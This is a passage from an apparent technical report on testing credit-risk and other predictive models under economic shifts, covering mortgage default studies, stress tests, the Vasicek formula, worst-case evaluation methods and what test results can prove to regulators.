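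Decision trees handle this kind of change badly because they compare inputs with fixed cut-offs. Unemployment in the training period was between 4.4% and 5.6%, so any useful cut-off had to lie in that range. A tree with a cut-off of 5.2%, for example, would make the same adjustment for a borrower at 10% unemployment as at 5.3%, even though that adjustment was suited to a slightly slow month in the boom. The same happens with house prices, which rose throughout the training period and later fell by as much as 13% in a year.

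Tan's alternative uses the same two figures to change how the model adds up a borrower's payment history. Economic data can control how quickly old arrears fade and how heavily new ones count, as the monotonicity proof allows. In the earlier example, monthly exposures of 2, 4 and 1 gave a running total of 3.5 when half of the total carried over each month. If 80% carries over because unemployment is high, the same history gives a total of about 5.5.

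This raised the AUC on the crisis loans by 0.015 to 0.021, depending on the random numbers used in training. Tan repeated the test on loans from Freddie Mac, another American company that buys mortgages, and got a gain of 0.006 to 0.013. The Freddie Mac range is more trustworthy because Tan fixed the whole procedure before looking at those loans. Adding the same kind of memory without the economic data made almost no difference in the crisis.

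If a lender had used the Fannie Mae scores to accept the safest 80% of the crisis loans, the economic data would have helped it avoid 9 to 21 defaults per 10,000 accepted loans. At 90%, the gain would have been too small to rely on.

The source of the gain matters more than its size, because the test pools loans from several years and a model can raise its AUC just by giving loans from bad years higher risk scores. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 borrowers from a bad year default, and 20 of 1,000 from a good year. A model that gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 0.5. Giving everyone from the bad year the same higher score raises the AUC to 0.68, even though the model still doesn't rank borrowers within either year.

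Tan checked for this by replacing national house prices with prices in each borrower's state. If the economic data had helped to rank borrowers within a year, the more precise figures should have helped further. They produced no clear gain within years, and Tan concludes that the improvement came from comparing loans from different years. This would be of little help to a lender choosing among people who apply in the same week, but the lender could use the scores to decide when to tighten its rules for everyone.

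Tan also tried replacing the economic data with the date. On mixed years the date worked about as well. On the crisis loans it lowered the AUC by 0.021 in one run and 0.046 in another, because the model extended a trend from the boom into years when it no longer held. The design using the date and the one using economic figures as plain inputs would therefore both have passed an ordinary held-out test, even though both lowered performance in the crash.

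Chance in training had a similar effect. Tan built ten versions of the model with economic data in its memory that differed only in their random numbers. On mixed years, every version gained between 0.013 and 0.014. On the crisis loans, the results ranged from a loss of 0.011 to a gain of 0.018. This is underspecification in a real credit model, and the held-out test did not reveal it. The steadier gains of 0.015 to 0.021 appeared only when Tan averaged the predictions of five versions of the decision trees. A lender that trained one version and tested it once could have found either a gain or a loss on the crisis loans.

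### Whether a lender could have built the model in time

An out-of-time test fairly imitates the past only if the developer uses no information, including loan outcomes, that was unknown at the time. Tan's model needs 12 months of payments and another 24 months to establish whether the borrower defaulted, so each training loan takes three years to become usable.

| Loan made in | Model scores it in | Outcome complete in |
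|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | December 2005 | December 2007 |
| December 2005 | December 2006 | December 2008 |
| January 2007 | January 2008 | January 2010 |

Tan's training data run to the end of 2005, so they include outcomes up to the end of 2008. By then the crash was well under way, and some of the defaults the model learned from were part of it. No lender could have trained this model by January 2008, when the first test loan was a year old and ready for scoring.

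Tan partly addresses this problem by testing an earlier cut-off. A model trained only on loans from 2004 would have had all its outcomes by December 2007, just in time for the first test loans. With that cut-off, the economic data still improved the ranking of the crisis loans, but by only 0.009 and 0.004 in the two runs, compared with 0.021 and 0.016 with the original cut-off. More than half of the original gain therefore depended on outcomes that arrived too late for the first test loans. Tan's explanation for the smaller gain is that a single year of loans contains too little economic variation for the model to learn from.

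The same objection applies to the model that Kiefer and Mayock trained on loans from 2006, because a lender would not have known all of those loans' outcomes until the end of 2008. At the start of 2007, the most recent year of loans with complete outcomes was 2004, and only 3.5% of that year's purchase loans had defaulted. A real forecast for 2007 would probably have been less accurate than the table suggests.

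Hindsight can also affect the design. A developer working today includes house prices and unemployment because they know the crash involved both, whereas a developer in 2005 might have worried about interest rates or oil. Fixing the analysis in advance, as Tan did, prevents developers from picking the most flattering result, but they still know which recession they are about to test.

A model can also do well on one out-of-time test and poorly on a later one. Tan trained models on loans from the consumer lender Home Credit up to week 64 and tested them on weeks 65 to 91. Adding the memory of past payments, without economic data, appeared to stop a gradual decline in the model's ranking. Tan then submitted the same models to a public competition with hidden test data from later weeks. The memory lowered the competition score, which rewards good ranking and penalises a downward trend, from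 0.209 to 0.044 on the final test data. A second version lowered it to 0.137. The country is undisclosed, so Tan couldn't try adding economic data.

### Lenders that stopped collecting information

The models in use before the crash had started to fail while the economy was still growing. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) trained a model to predict defaults on American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records. They used loans from 1997 to 2000 to train the model, then applied it to later ones. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, but the model predicted only about 6%. House prices rose throughout those two years.

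Rajan and colleagues blame securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans this way between 1997 and 2000, and about 70% from 2001. Suppose an applicant has a mediocre credit score, and a loan officer would learn by interviewing him that his employer is about to close. If the lender plans to keep the loan, that knowledge is worth the cost of the interview. If it plans to sell the loan, investors will base their price on the credit score and other recorded facts, because they can't verify what an officer hears in an interview. The lender then saves money by skipping the interview, and approves the loan.

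Borrowers with the same recorded data become riskier. The same kind of concept shift occurred when the experienced loan officer was replaced in the earlier example, but here it affects an entire market. It is also a case of the Lucas critique, since the old relationship between credit scores and default held only while lenders screened borrowers in the old way.

Several findings support this account. In 1997, credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were using little else. From 2003, the model's errors were larger for loans with little documentation, where an interview would have mattered most. Rajan and colleagues also trained a model on the earliest loans with little documentation and tested it on those from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation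 grew rapidly. The average error was close to zero.

Interest rates among people with the same credit score became more alike, especially at low scores. This counts against another explanation they considered, that cheaper funding had simply led lenders to accept riskier people. Lenders should then have charged the riskier borrowers more, which would have spread the rates out.

Falling house prices explain part of the error on the last loans made before the crash. The table shows how many percentage points higher the actual default rate was than the predicted rate.

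| Loans made in | Model trained on 1997–2000 | Model retrained every year | Retrained, with later house prices included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Retraining removed a little under half of the error. Adding the actual change in house prices over the following two years removed roughly half of what was left. Lenders could not have fully applied either remedy in 2006, because they did not yet know the later prices or the full outcomes of the loans made in 2005.

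Securitisation can't fully explain why default models are unstable. Kiefer and Mayock note that this kind of securitisation collapsed around 2008, yet the models they trained on later loans were still unreliable. For example, a model trained on purchase loans from 2009 overpredicted defaults in 2015 by 42%, even with perfect economic forecasts. The more general lesson is probably in the journal version of *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), where lenders favour loans that look good on the facts they report to investors, even if unreported facts point to a weaker borrower. Any organisation that rewards people for good scores may give them a similar reason to ignore other information.

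### Payment holidays and the meaning of a default

A test also depends on outcomes meaning the same thing in both periods, which they didn't during the pandemic. The CARES Act, an American relief law of 2020, let many borrowers temporarily pause or reduce their payments, an arrangement called forbearance.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 borrowers pause their payments for six months under a forbearance scheme. Without the scheme, 20 of them would have defaulted, and the other 40 paused as a precaution. The lender's records will show 60 defaults if they treat paused payments as missed, and none if they treat these borrowers as up to date. A model that correctly identified the 20 borrowers in trouble would appear to be wrong by 40 in the first case and by 20 in the second. Forbearance also changes what happens, because some of the 20 will find new jobs during the pause and never default.

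Tan repeated the mortgage test for this period, training on loans from 2015 and 2016 and testing on loans from 2020 and 2021. Tan did not assume which way forbearance had distorted the records. Forbearance affected the model's inputs as well as the outcomes. Among loans made in the first three months of 2020, 7.2% had a code for forbearance or a similar arrangement in the year of payments that the model used. By 2021 the share had fallen to about 0.5%.

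The economic data helped much less in the pandemic than in the housing crash. On Fannie Mae loans they raised the AUC by 0.004 to 0.005, less than they added on mixed years from the same period. On Freddie Mac loans the gains were 0.001 and 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. Unemployment reached 14.8%, far above its peak in the housing crash, but fell within months while house prices boomed. The default rate was 0.7% for loans made in 2020 and 1.0% for those made in 2021, close to the rate before the pandemic. A forecast based on the housing crash would have predicted far more defaults at 14.8% unemployment.

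The pandemic test is weak evidence about how a model performs when many people suddenly lose their jobs. For a loan made in January 2020, only defaults after January 2021 counted, and the worst of the layoffs was over by then. Most borrowers who were in the middle of their outcome period during the layoffs had taken out loans between 2017 and 2019. Tan had to exclude those years because the relief law changed the records halfway through.

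Even without emergency laws, the measured default rate depends on how loans are classified. About a third of the crisis loans in Tan's main test ended early because the borrower repaid in full, usually by refinancing or selling, and Tan counted nearly all of these as loans that didn't default. Excluding them raises the default rate from 4.4% to 6.4%. A lender that compares its own predictions with published default rates needs to check how the publisher counted loans that were repaid early.

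### Zillow's house purchases

A price shock can be a slowdown in growth as well as a crash. The American property company Zillow used to buy, repair and resell houses, basing its offers partly on its own price forecasts. House prices rose extremely fast during the pandemic, and then the growth slowed. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its house-buying business, after losing hundreds of millions of dollars on houses it had bought for more than it expected to get back. Its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices.

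Zillow's losses could also have happened without its forecasts getting worse. Press reports at the time described a push to buy more houses by making higher offers. A shortage of builders also delayed repairs, so Zillow sold some houses later than planned, in a cooler market.

Owners' decisions can also turn accurate forecasts into losses. Suppose 100 houses are each worth $300,000, and a company offers $280,000 for half of them and $320,000 for the rest. A test on all 100 houses would show no bias, because the offers are correct on average. But owners who know what their houses are worth accept only the high offers, so the company overpays by $20,000 for every house it buys. If prices are rising by 20% a year, the gain over about four months of repairs can offset this loss. When growth slows, the loss shows up in the company's results, even though its forecasts are no worse.

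The size of Zillow's losses can't show how much each of these causes contributed, so the case is poor evidence of how accurate price models are when a market turns. But it does show that testing the forecasts alone would have missed much of what determined the result.

### Faulty inputs in stressed markets

Recessions and faulty inputs can also coincide, and a model might tolerate typing errors in good years but not in bad ones. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) tests for this in loans from the American online lender LendingClub. It divides loans from 2014 and 2015 into calm and stressed periods using the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing, and trains a separate model on each group. It then shifts the inputs slightly in the directions that do the most damage, using the same type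 of attack as Baviskar's other study but with twice the maximum change.

| | Calm periods | Stressed periods |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the attack | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AUC after the attack | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Rise in expected loss | 213% | 198% |

The AUC fell almost twice as far in the stressed periods, and Baviskar concludes that economic stress makes models more fragile. The other two measures show a slight difference in the opposite direction.

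The AUC of 1.000 before the attack is a bigger problem, because real credit models don't come close to a perfect ranking. Baviskar attributes the score to how clearly the chosen features separate the two groups, but the inputs more likely included something recorded after the default, such as money recovered from the borrower. A lender wouldn't have that information when it made the loan, so the attack may have tested a model that no lender could use.

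The stressed periods were also mild. Share prices were volatile, but 18.2% of borrowers in the stressed test defaulted, compared with 17.4% in the calm one. Each period also had its own model, so the difference in how much harm small errors did could come from the models rather than the economy. Whether small errors do more harm in a recession is a good question, but the study is very weak evidence that they do.

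Mortgage records from the crash could provide better evidence because their faults occurred naturally. In Tan's data, 8.6% of loans have gaps in their monthly reports. The baseline model's AUC was 0.781 on these loans, compared with 0.885 on a random mix of loans. Borrowers with incomplete records may be harder to predict for other reasons, which could explain part of the difference. A developer could isolate the effect of the gaps by deleting months at random from complete records, then comparing how far the AUC falls for loans made in the boom and for loans made just before the crash.

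## Scenarios and worst-case calculations for conditions not yet seen

The next recession may combine unemployment, prices and interest rates in a way that no past recession did, so a lender can't rely only on replaying old ones. Banks also use stress scenarios, in which they assume future paths for economic variables such as unemployment and calculate what would follow. Statisticians have also developed methods for finding the worst result that any change of a limited size could produce, without specifying a scenario.

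### How a stress scenario leads to a loss figure

In a bank stress test, the tester chooses a path for unemployment, house prices and other variables, and a model uses that path to predict how many loans will default. The loss is the number of defaults multiplied by the amount the bank wouldn't recover on each loan.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 loans of €10,000 each. In its six good years, 2% of borrowers defaulted when unemployment was 4%, and 2.5% when it was 5%. The scenario sets unemployment at 10%. If each extra point of unemployment adds half a point to the default rate, 5% of borrowers default. If each extra point multiplies the default rate by 1.25, the rate reaches 7.6%. If the lender recovers 40% of each defaulted loan, it loses €3.0 million under the additive rule and €4.6 million under the multiplicative one. Both rules fit the six good years perfectly, because they differ only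 at levels of unemployment that those years never reached.

In the latest US exercise, the *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test*, the Federal Reserve tested 32 large banks against one hypothetical recession. The table compares that scenario with the previous year's.

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% (up 5.9 points) | 10% (up 5.5 points) |
| Economic output | −7.8% | −4.6% |
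| House prices | −33% | −30% |
| Commercial property prices | −30% | −39% |
| Share prices | −50% | −58% |

In the 2026 scenario, the banks lose $708 billion over nine quarters. Their main capital ratio, which compares shareholders' money with risk-weighted assets, falls from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, still above the required minimum of 4.5%. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) puts the loss rate at 17.1% for credit cards and 1.5% for ordinary mortgages.

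The European Banking Authority (EBA) runs a similar exercise. In the scenario for the latest completed test, output falls by 6.3% and unemployment rises by 5.8 points between 2024 and 2027, according to the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025). The next test, in 2027, will cover 63 banks. The banks will calculate the effects themselves using a common method, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA issues draft methodology and templates for 2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026).

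These exercises test whether a bank has enough capital and don't validate its scoring model. A bank with a poor model can pass if it has plenty of capital or income. In the American scenario, the 32 banks earn $719 billion before losses, so as a group they roughly break even. The Federal Reserve also projects the losses with its own models, using data from the banks. For ten of the banks it projects a credit card loss rate of exactly 17.4%, which looks like a standard value for banks whose own data it couldn't use. Because the ten banks share this figure, it can't show how well any one of them ranks its applicants.

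A scenario also doesn't come with a probability, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns against reading its scenarios as predictions. Even a lender whose scenario matched the economy's later course could get the defaults wrong, as Kiefer and Mayock's models did when they used the true economic figures for the housing crash.

A lender could adapt the method to its scoring model by estimating a separate default rate for each group of borrowers under the scenario, then recalculating the AUC and the calibration. It would need to know how strongly each group's default rate responds to unemployment, and its data from six good years contain little information about that.

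### A formula for a bad year

The Vasicek one-factor formula replaces the whole path of the economy with one number, z, which is higher in worse years. The Basel Committee is the body of supervisors that writes international capital rules for banks. Its 2005 paper, *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*, explains how the formula became the basis of those rules.

Let p be a borrower's chance of default averaged over good and bad years. The formula sums up the borrower's finances in a single number,

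X = −√ρ z + √(1 − ρ) ε

where z is the same for everyone and ε is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve. The correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of X depends on the economy. The borrower defaults if X is below Φ⁻¹(p), the point on the bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For a given z, this happens when ε is below (Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ z) / √(1 − ρ). The chance of default in a year of type z is therefore

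PD(z) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ z) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ gives the share of the curve below a point.

For a p of 2%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.054. In a one-in-twenty bad year, z is 1.645. If ρ is 0.15, the fraction is (−2.054 + 0.637) / 0.922 = −1.537, and 6.2% of the curve lies below that point. If ρ is 0.05, the share falls to 4.2%, so the lender's forecast for a bad year depends heavily on ρ.

The Basel Committee sets ρ at 0.15 for mortgages and 0.04 for revolving credit such as credit cards. For most other consumer loans it uses a formula that gives about 0.095 when p is 2%. *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model* (Bansal, Goud and Majumdar, 2026) estimates ρ from American banks' losses up to 2025, and gets 0.016 for credit cards and 0.256 for home loans. The table shows what each value implies for borrowers with a p of 2%. The last column uses the one-in-a-thousand year for which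 the Basel rules set capital.

| Correlation ρ | Origin of the value | Default rate, 1-in-20 year | Default rate, 1-in-1,000 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | Bansal and colleagues, credit cards | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.04 | Basel Committee, revolving credit | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.095 | Basel Committee, other consumer loans | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.15 | Basel Committee, mortgages | 6.2% | 17.6% |
| 0.256 | Bansal and colleagues, home loans | 7.8% | 28.5% |

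The two sets of values aren't strictly comparable, because Bansal and colleagues used accounting losses rather than counts of defaults. The official values also aren't pure measurements, because the Basel Committee "reverse engineered" those for consumer loans, choosing correlations so that the formula roughly reproduced large banks' own capital figures and supervisors' records of past losses.

The correlation ρ may not be constant. In all eleven loan categories that Bansal and colleagues studied, a correlation that changes over time fitted the data better than a fixed one. In one version of their model, the correlation for home loans averaged 0.18 but was above 0.69 in the highest 5% of quarters. A lender that used the average would underestimate how many borrowers default together at the worst times.

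Estimating ρ requires a record of several downturns, which few lenders have. *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017) notes that a common method tends to underestimate ρ, and by more when the record is shorter. Pinera-Esquivel (2024), in *Estimating Default Probability and Correlation using Stan*, simulated records of 20 periods with known correlations. When the true value was 0.1, the 95% intervals from two standard methods did not include it. A Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior assumption about ρ, captured the true value in all four simulated records.

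The problem is extreme for a lender with data only from good years. Suppose its yearly default rates were all between 1.9% and 2.1%. The variation between years is so small that the estimate of ρ is about 0.0003, and the predicted default rate in a one-in-twenty bad year is 2.15%. The lender would conclude that recessions hardly affect its borrowers, even though its data don't include a recession.

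Good years also distort the estimate of p. With ρ at 0.15 and a true p of 2%, the default rate in a typical year (z = 0) is only 1.3%, because rare bad years pull up the average. A lender that used 1.3% as its p would predict a default rate of 4.2% in a one-in-twenty bad year, instead of 6.2%.

The formula also can't show the model's ranking of borrowers getting worse if it uses the same ρ for everyone, because a higher p then always gives a higher risk in a bad year. But suppose one group has a p of 2% and a ρ of 0.15, and another has a p of 3% and a ρ of 0.04. In the one-in-twenty year, the default rate is 6.2% in the first group and 5.7% in the second. To find out whether its ranking might reverse like this, the lender would need a separate ρ for each group, which is even harder to estimate.

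### The worst group of a given size

A lender that doesn't trust any scenario can look for the group of past borrowers on whom its model does worst. Suppose a yes-or-no model misclassifies 5% of borrowers. The error rate in any group containing at least a fifth of the borrowers can be at most 5% / 0.2 = 25%, which occurs when the group is exactly a fifth of the borrowers and includes all the mistakes.

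The ceiling can be calculated from the average error alone. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, get a lower figure by limiting how the group can be chosen. The analyst picks some attributes, such as age and region, and estimates the average error for each combination of them. The worst case for a group that makes up a fraction α of the population is then the average error over the fraction α with the highest estimates.

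If five equally large types of borrower have error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 14%, the overall error is 5%, but the error is 14% for the worst fifth of borrowers and 9.5% for the worst two fifths. The analyst can also set a highest acceptable error, such as 10%, and find the smallest group size that guarantees an average error no higher than that. Here the size is 36%, because the worst 36% of borrowers have an average error of exactly 10%. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness, and a smaller one is better.

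The method doesn't require anyone to list the groups in advance. In Li and colleagues' example of a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the error varied much more by age and race together than by either alone. For these data, they suggest a group size of 5%, which is the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

The worst-case error across all groups that make up a fifth of the old borrowers also limits the error for any new mix in which no type of borrower is more than five times as common as before. In the example, the error would stay at or below 14%, provided that the model's error for each type didn't change. This limit applies to a covariate shift but not to a recession that changes how often people with the same details default.

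An analyst can allow for that by treating the outcome as one of the attributes, so that defaulters can become more common among people with identical forms. The worst fifth can then contain all of the model's mistakes, which raises the limit back to 25%.

### The worst distribution within a distance

In a distributionally robust evaluation, the analyst chooses a way to measure how far a new population is from the old one, sets a maximum distance and finds the population within it on which the model does worst. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that finding the worst group of a given size is a special case of this method. In that special case, the distance depends only on the largest factor by which any kind of example becomes more common.

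A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of that factor for each kind of case and averages it over the new population. If the outcome is free to change, the worst population makes all the model's mistakes more common by one factor and all its correct answers less common by another. For an old error rate e and a new one q, the distance is

D = q ln(q / e) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − e))

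With e at 5%, the worst q is about 8% at a distance of 0.01, 17% at 0.1 and 38% at 0.5.

Few people have a sense of whether a recession corresponds to a distance of 0.01 or 0.5, but a lender can estimate it roughly from a scenario. If the default rate rises from 2% to 6.2% and nothing else changes, the distance is about 0.03, and the model's error could rise from 5% to 11% within that distance. The assumed severity of the recession then comes from the Vasicek formula, whose ρ is uncertain.

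Li and colleagues object to such distances because researchers choose them for mathematical convenience. The resulting sets of populations are often hard to interpret, and models trained for the worst case in each set tend to be too cautious.

### Holding part of the population fixed

A system may perform badly in a worst case only because the case is unrealistic. A hospital that wants to know what happens when doctors order more blood tests learns little from a worst case in which every patient is 90 years old. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore split the variables into those whose distribution stays fixed, those whose distribution may shift, and those that depend on the others in the same way as before. The analyst then looks for the group of a given size on which the system performs worst, requiring the fixed variables to keep their original distribution within that group.

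They tested this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The records covered 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, and they used 10,000 held-out patients for the evaluation. They kept demographics and the presence of sepsis fixed but let the decision to order a laboratory test vary.

Doctors at that hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients overall, but for 23% in the 39% of the sample where the model did worst. Doctors at a second hospital with similar patients also ordered it for 23%. The model was less accurate at the second hospital than at the first, and its accuracy there was roughly equal to the worst case that the researchers had estimated from the first hospital's records alone. They also found that the model did worst where doctors tested patients widely instead of choosing those likely to have sepsis, which a supplier could state on a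 warning label.

This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from two hospitals in one network. The researchers used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose which worst case to compare. A hospital could look up its own rate before buying the system, but a lender can't know how many borrowers will lose their jobs next year.

Li and colleagues argue that the proof behind the method's confidence intervals contains an error, because the correction for estimation mistakes doesn't properly handle the cut-off that defines the worst group. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the method, but the OECD says it hasn't vetted the entries, so a provider shouldn't present the listing as an endorsement.

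A lender could apply the same idea to job losses. Suppose 4% of its past borrowers lost their jobs and 14% of those defaulted, compared with 1.5% of everyone else, for an overall rate of 2%. Keeping age, region and debt fixed, the lender raises the share who lose their jobs to 12%, and the estimated default rate rises to 3%. But the past borrowers lost their jobs while other employers were hiring. If jobless borrowers default at 28% in a slump because they can't find new work, the overall rate is 4.7%. The method gives 3% because it assumes that the default rate among jobless borrowers stays at 14%, but the lender most needs to know how that rate would change in a recession.

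### The smallest shift that causes failure

In a stability evaluation, the developer sets an unacceptable level of error and finds the smallest change in the population that would produce it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes this as more intuitive than a worst-case evaluation, because the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how large a shift to allow.

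The Vasicek formula gives a simple version of this calculation. Suppose a lender whose p is 2% starts losing money when 5% of its borrowers default in a year. If ρ is 0.15, solving PD(z) = 5% gives z = 1.39, and a year at least that bad comes about once in 12 years. If ρ is 0.05, z is 2.01 and such a year comes about once in 46 years. A board of directors can discuss these figures, but they are no more reliable than the estimate of ρ.

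*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) allows two kinds of change at once. Data corruption alters the values on the forms, while reweighting makes some past cases more common and others rarer. Each change carries a penalty, and the stability score is the lowest total penalty at which the error reaches the unacceptable level. Two settings determine how large the penalty for corruption is relative to the penalty for reweighting.

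Reweighting alone reveals little beyond the error rate of a yes-or-no model if any case can become more common. Every model with a 5% error then has the same score, because the smallest shift that raises the error always gives more weight to the mistakes. Including corrupted data distinguishes between these models. If many borrowers are just on the right side of the cut-off, tiny changes to their forms produce new mistakes, so the model fails under a smaller change than one whose borrowers are mostly far from the cut-off.

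Blanchet and colleagues compared three ways of training small neural networks to predict incomes in California. A network trained on deliberately altered inputs was the most stable when the stability measure put a low penalty on corrupting the data, while one trained to give more weight to its worst mistakes was the most stable when the penalty on reweighting the cases was low. They found similar patterns in data on health insurance and on 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients. A model trained to withstand bad data may therefore still be unstable when the mix of cases changes.

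They also calculated how far each input would have to change on its own to cause failure. For the income models, one of the most sensitive inputs was a field recording whether someone was American Indian, so they checked accuracy by race. The neural network was right about 72% of people in the worst-served group, compared with 82% overall. Retraining with changes to only the American Indian field improved accuracy for the worst-served group more than retraining with changes to all the racial fields. The method seems useful for finding weak points even if nobody can say how probable the shifts are.

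### How wide to draw the limits

A worst-case calculation depends on how much change it allows. A narrow limit may leave out conditions that later occur, but widening it raises the worst case until the result is no longer useful. For the model with a 5% error, the highest possible error is 10% if the worst group must contain at least half the borrowers, 25% if it must contain at least a fifth, and 100% if it must contain at least a twentieth. A lender learns nothing from the last figure, because no model's error can exceed 100%.

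The housing crash shows how wide a realistic limit would have to be. In Tan's mortgage records, defaulters were about 7.5 times as common among loans made in 2007 as among those made in 2004. A limit that allows any kind of case to become 7.5 times as common puts the ceiling at 38%. A ceiling that high would rule out almost any model, including ones that ranked borrowers well through the crash. In 2005, a developer would probably have chosen a much smaller factor, and the guarantee would not have covered the crash.

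The group for which a model performs worst may also be one whose outcomes are hard for any model to predict. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large study of patient records, describes this as a central difficulty, because the best achievable performance differs between groups. Its estimates were also imprecise for small groups with few events. None of the training methods it tested consistently improved results for the worst-served group over ordinary training, so a developer who finds a weakness may not be able to fix it.

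Worst-case calculations can't account for outcomes missing from the data, whatever limit is chosen. Suppose 300 of the lender's borrowers work at one factory and none has ever defaulted. If the lender counts each of them a hundred times, it still has no defaults among factory workers, so it learns nothing about what would happen if the factory closed. Subbaswamy and colleagues give a medical example, in which data from an emergency department can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where different things happen to patients.

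Blanchet and colleagues' method partly avoids this, because it can alter a defaulter's details until they match a factory worker's. The method measures the size of that change by how different the two people's details are, which has little to do with how likely the factory is to close.

These calculations are still worth doing, because they tie each result to an assumption that other people can examine. If a lender says only that its model is robust, a supervisor has nothing to check. If the lender says the error will stay below 25% as long as no kind of case becomes more than five times as common, the supervisor can check the arithmetic, then point out that mortgage defaulters became 7.5 times as common in the housing crash and ask why the lender stopped at five. The lender might reply that its loans are small and don't depend on house prices. They may not agree, but both can bring evidence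 about how bad a recession could get for these borrowers.

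## What robustness tests can prove to a regulator

Suppose the lender sends its supervisor the results of 3,000 fault tests, in which no damaged form led to a wrong decision, and a record of 100,000 loans from a past recession, with the model's predictions next to the outcomes. Despite its size, the loan record may be worth no more than about 100 independent loans as evidence of how many borrowers will default in other recessions.

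### Tests without a failure

If a system fails in a share p of cases and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the upper 95% confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. With 3,000 tests, the limit is about 0.1%, as in the earlier example of randomly damaged forms.

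A test that allows no failures will often reject systems that meet the limit. If the limit is 0.1%, a system that fails in 0.05% of cases has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. A longer test can allow some failures and still support the claim that the failure rate is below the limit.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to support a rate below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
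|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

The lender has to choose a row of the table before it starts testing. If it sees one failure and then extends the test until the results look better, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The limit still covers only forms damaged in the same way, so even three million clean results would be no evidence about a recession.

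### One recession with 100,000 loans

A tester can damage each form separately, which keeps the tests independent. Borrowers in a recession share the same layoffs and falling prices, so their outcomes are correlated. Let r be the correlation between any two borrowers' outcomes, where default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, and let σ² be the variance of a single outcome. The variance of the average of n outcomes contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², all divided by n²:

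variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent loans it would be σ² divided by the number of loans. The n correlated loans therefore carry as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 100,000 loans and an r of 0.01, that is 100. A million loans would also be worth about 100, because the result can never exceed 1/r.

This r is smaller than the correlation ρ in the Vasicek formula, which measures how closely borrowers' finances move together, rather than their defaults. For borrowers with an average default risk of 2%, the Basel Committee's ρ of 0.04 for credit cards corresponds to an r of about 0.005, and its ρ of 0.15 for mortgages to an r of about 0.024. One year of card loans then provides at most as much information as about 190 independent loans, and one year of mortgages only as much as about 40.

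Suppose the lender wants to estimate the average default rate over good and bad years, and the true figure is 2%. With 100,000 independent loans, the margin of error would be about 0.1 percentage points. With an r of 0.01, it would be about 2.7 points, more than the rate itself.

The 100,000 loans give very precise results for the recession they come from. For the next recession, they may be better evidence of how well the system will rank borrowers by risk than of how many will default, unless that recession hits different industries.

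### Three recessions on record

The lender can improve its evidence by finding records from more recessions. Suppose it has records from three, in which its model's AUC fell by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. If the next recession is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the four by the fall in AUC is equally likely, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the AUC will fall by more than 0.06. With k past recessions, the chance that the next one is the worst is 1/(k + 1).

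There is a 25% chance that the AUC will fall by more than 0.06, however many loans each record contains. To get the chance down to 5%, the lender would need records of 19 recessions, which would take about 190 years at one recession per decade. The calculation gives no limit on how much worse the next recession could be.

Even the 25% is probably too low, because developers know how the three past recessions went and may have dropped designs that did badly in them. Government support could lower the figure, as forbearance did during the pandemic, but a lender can hardly count on that support.

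### What the AI Act asks a provider to show

Article 9 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The article doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, and the Act doesn't specify how many tests a provider must run or how many recessions the tests must cover.

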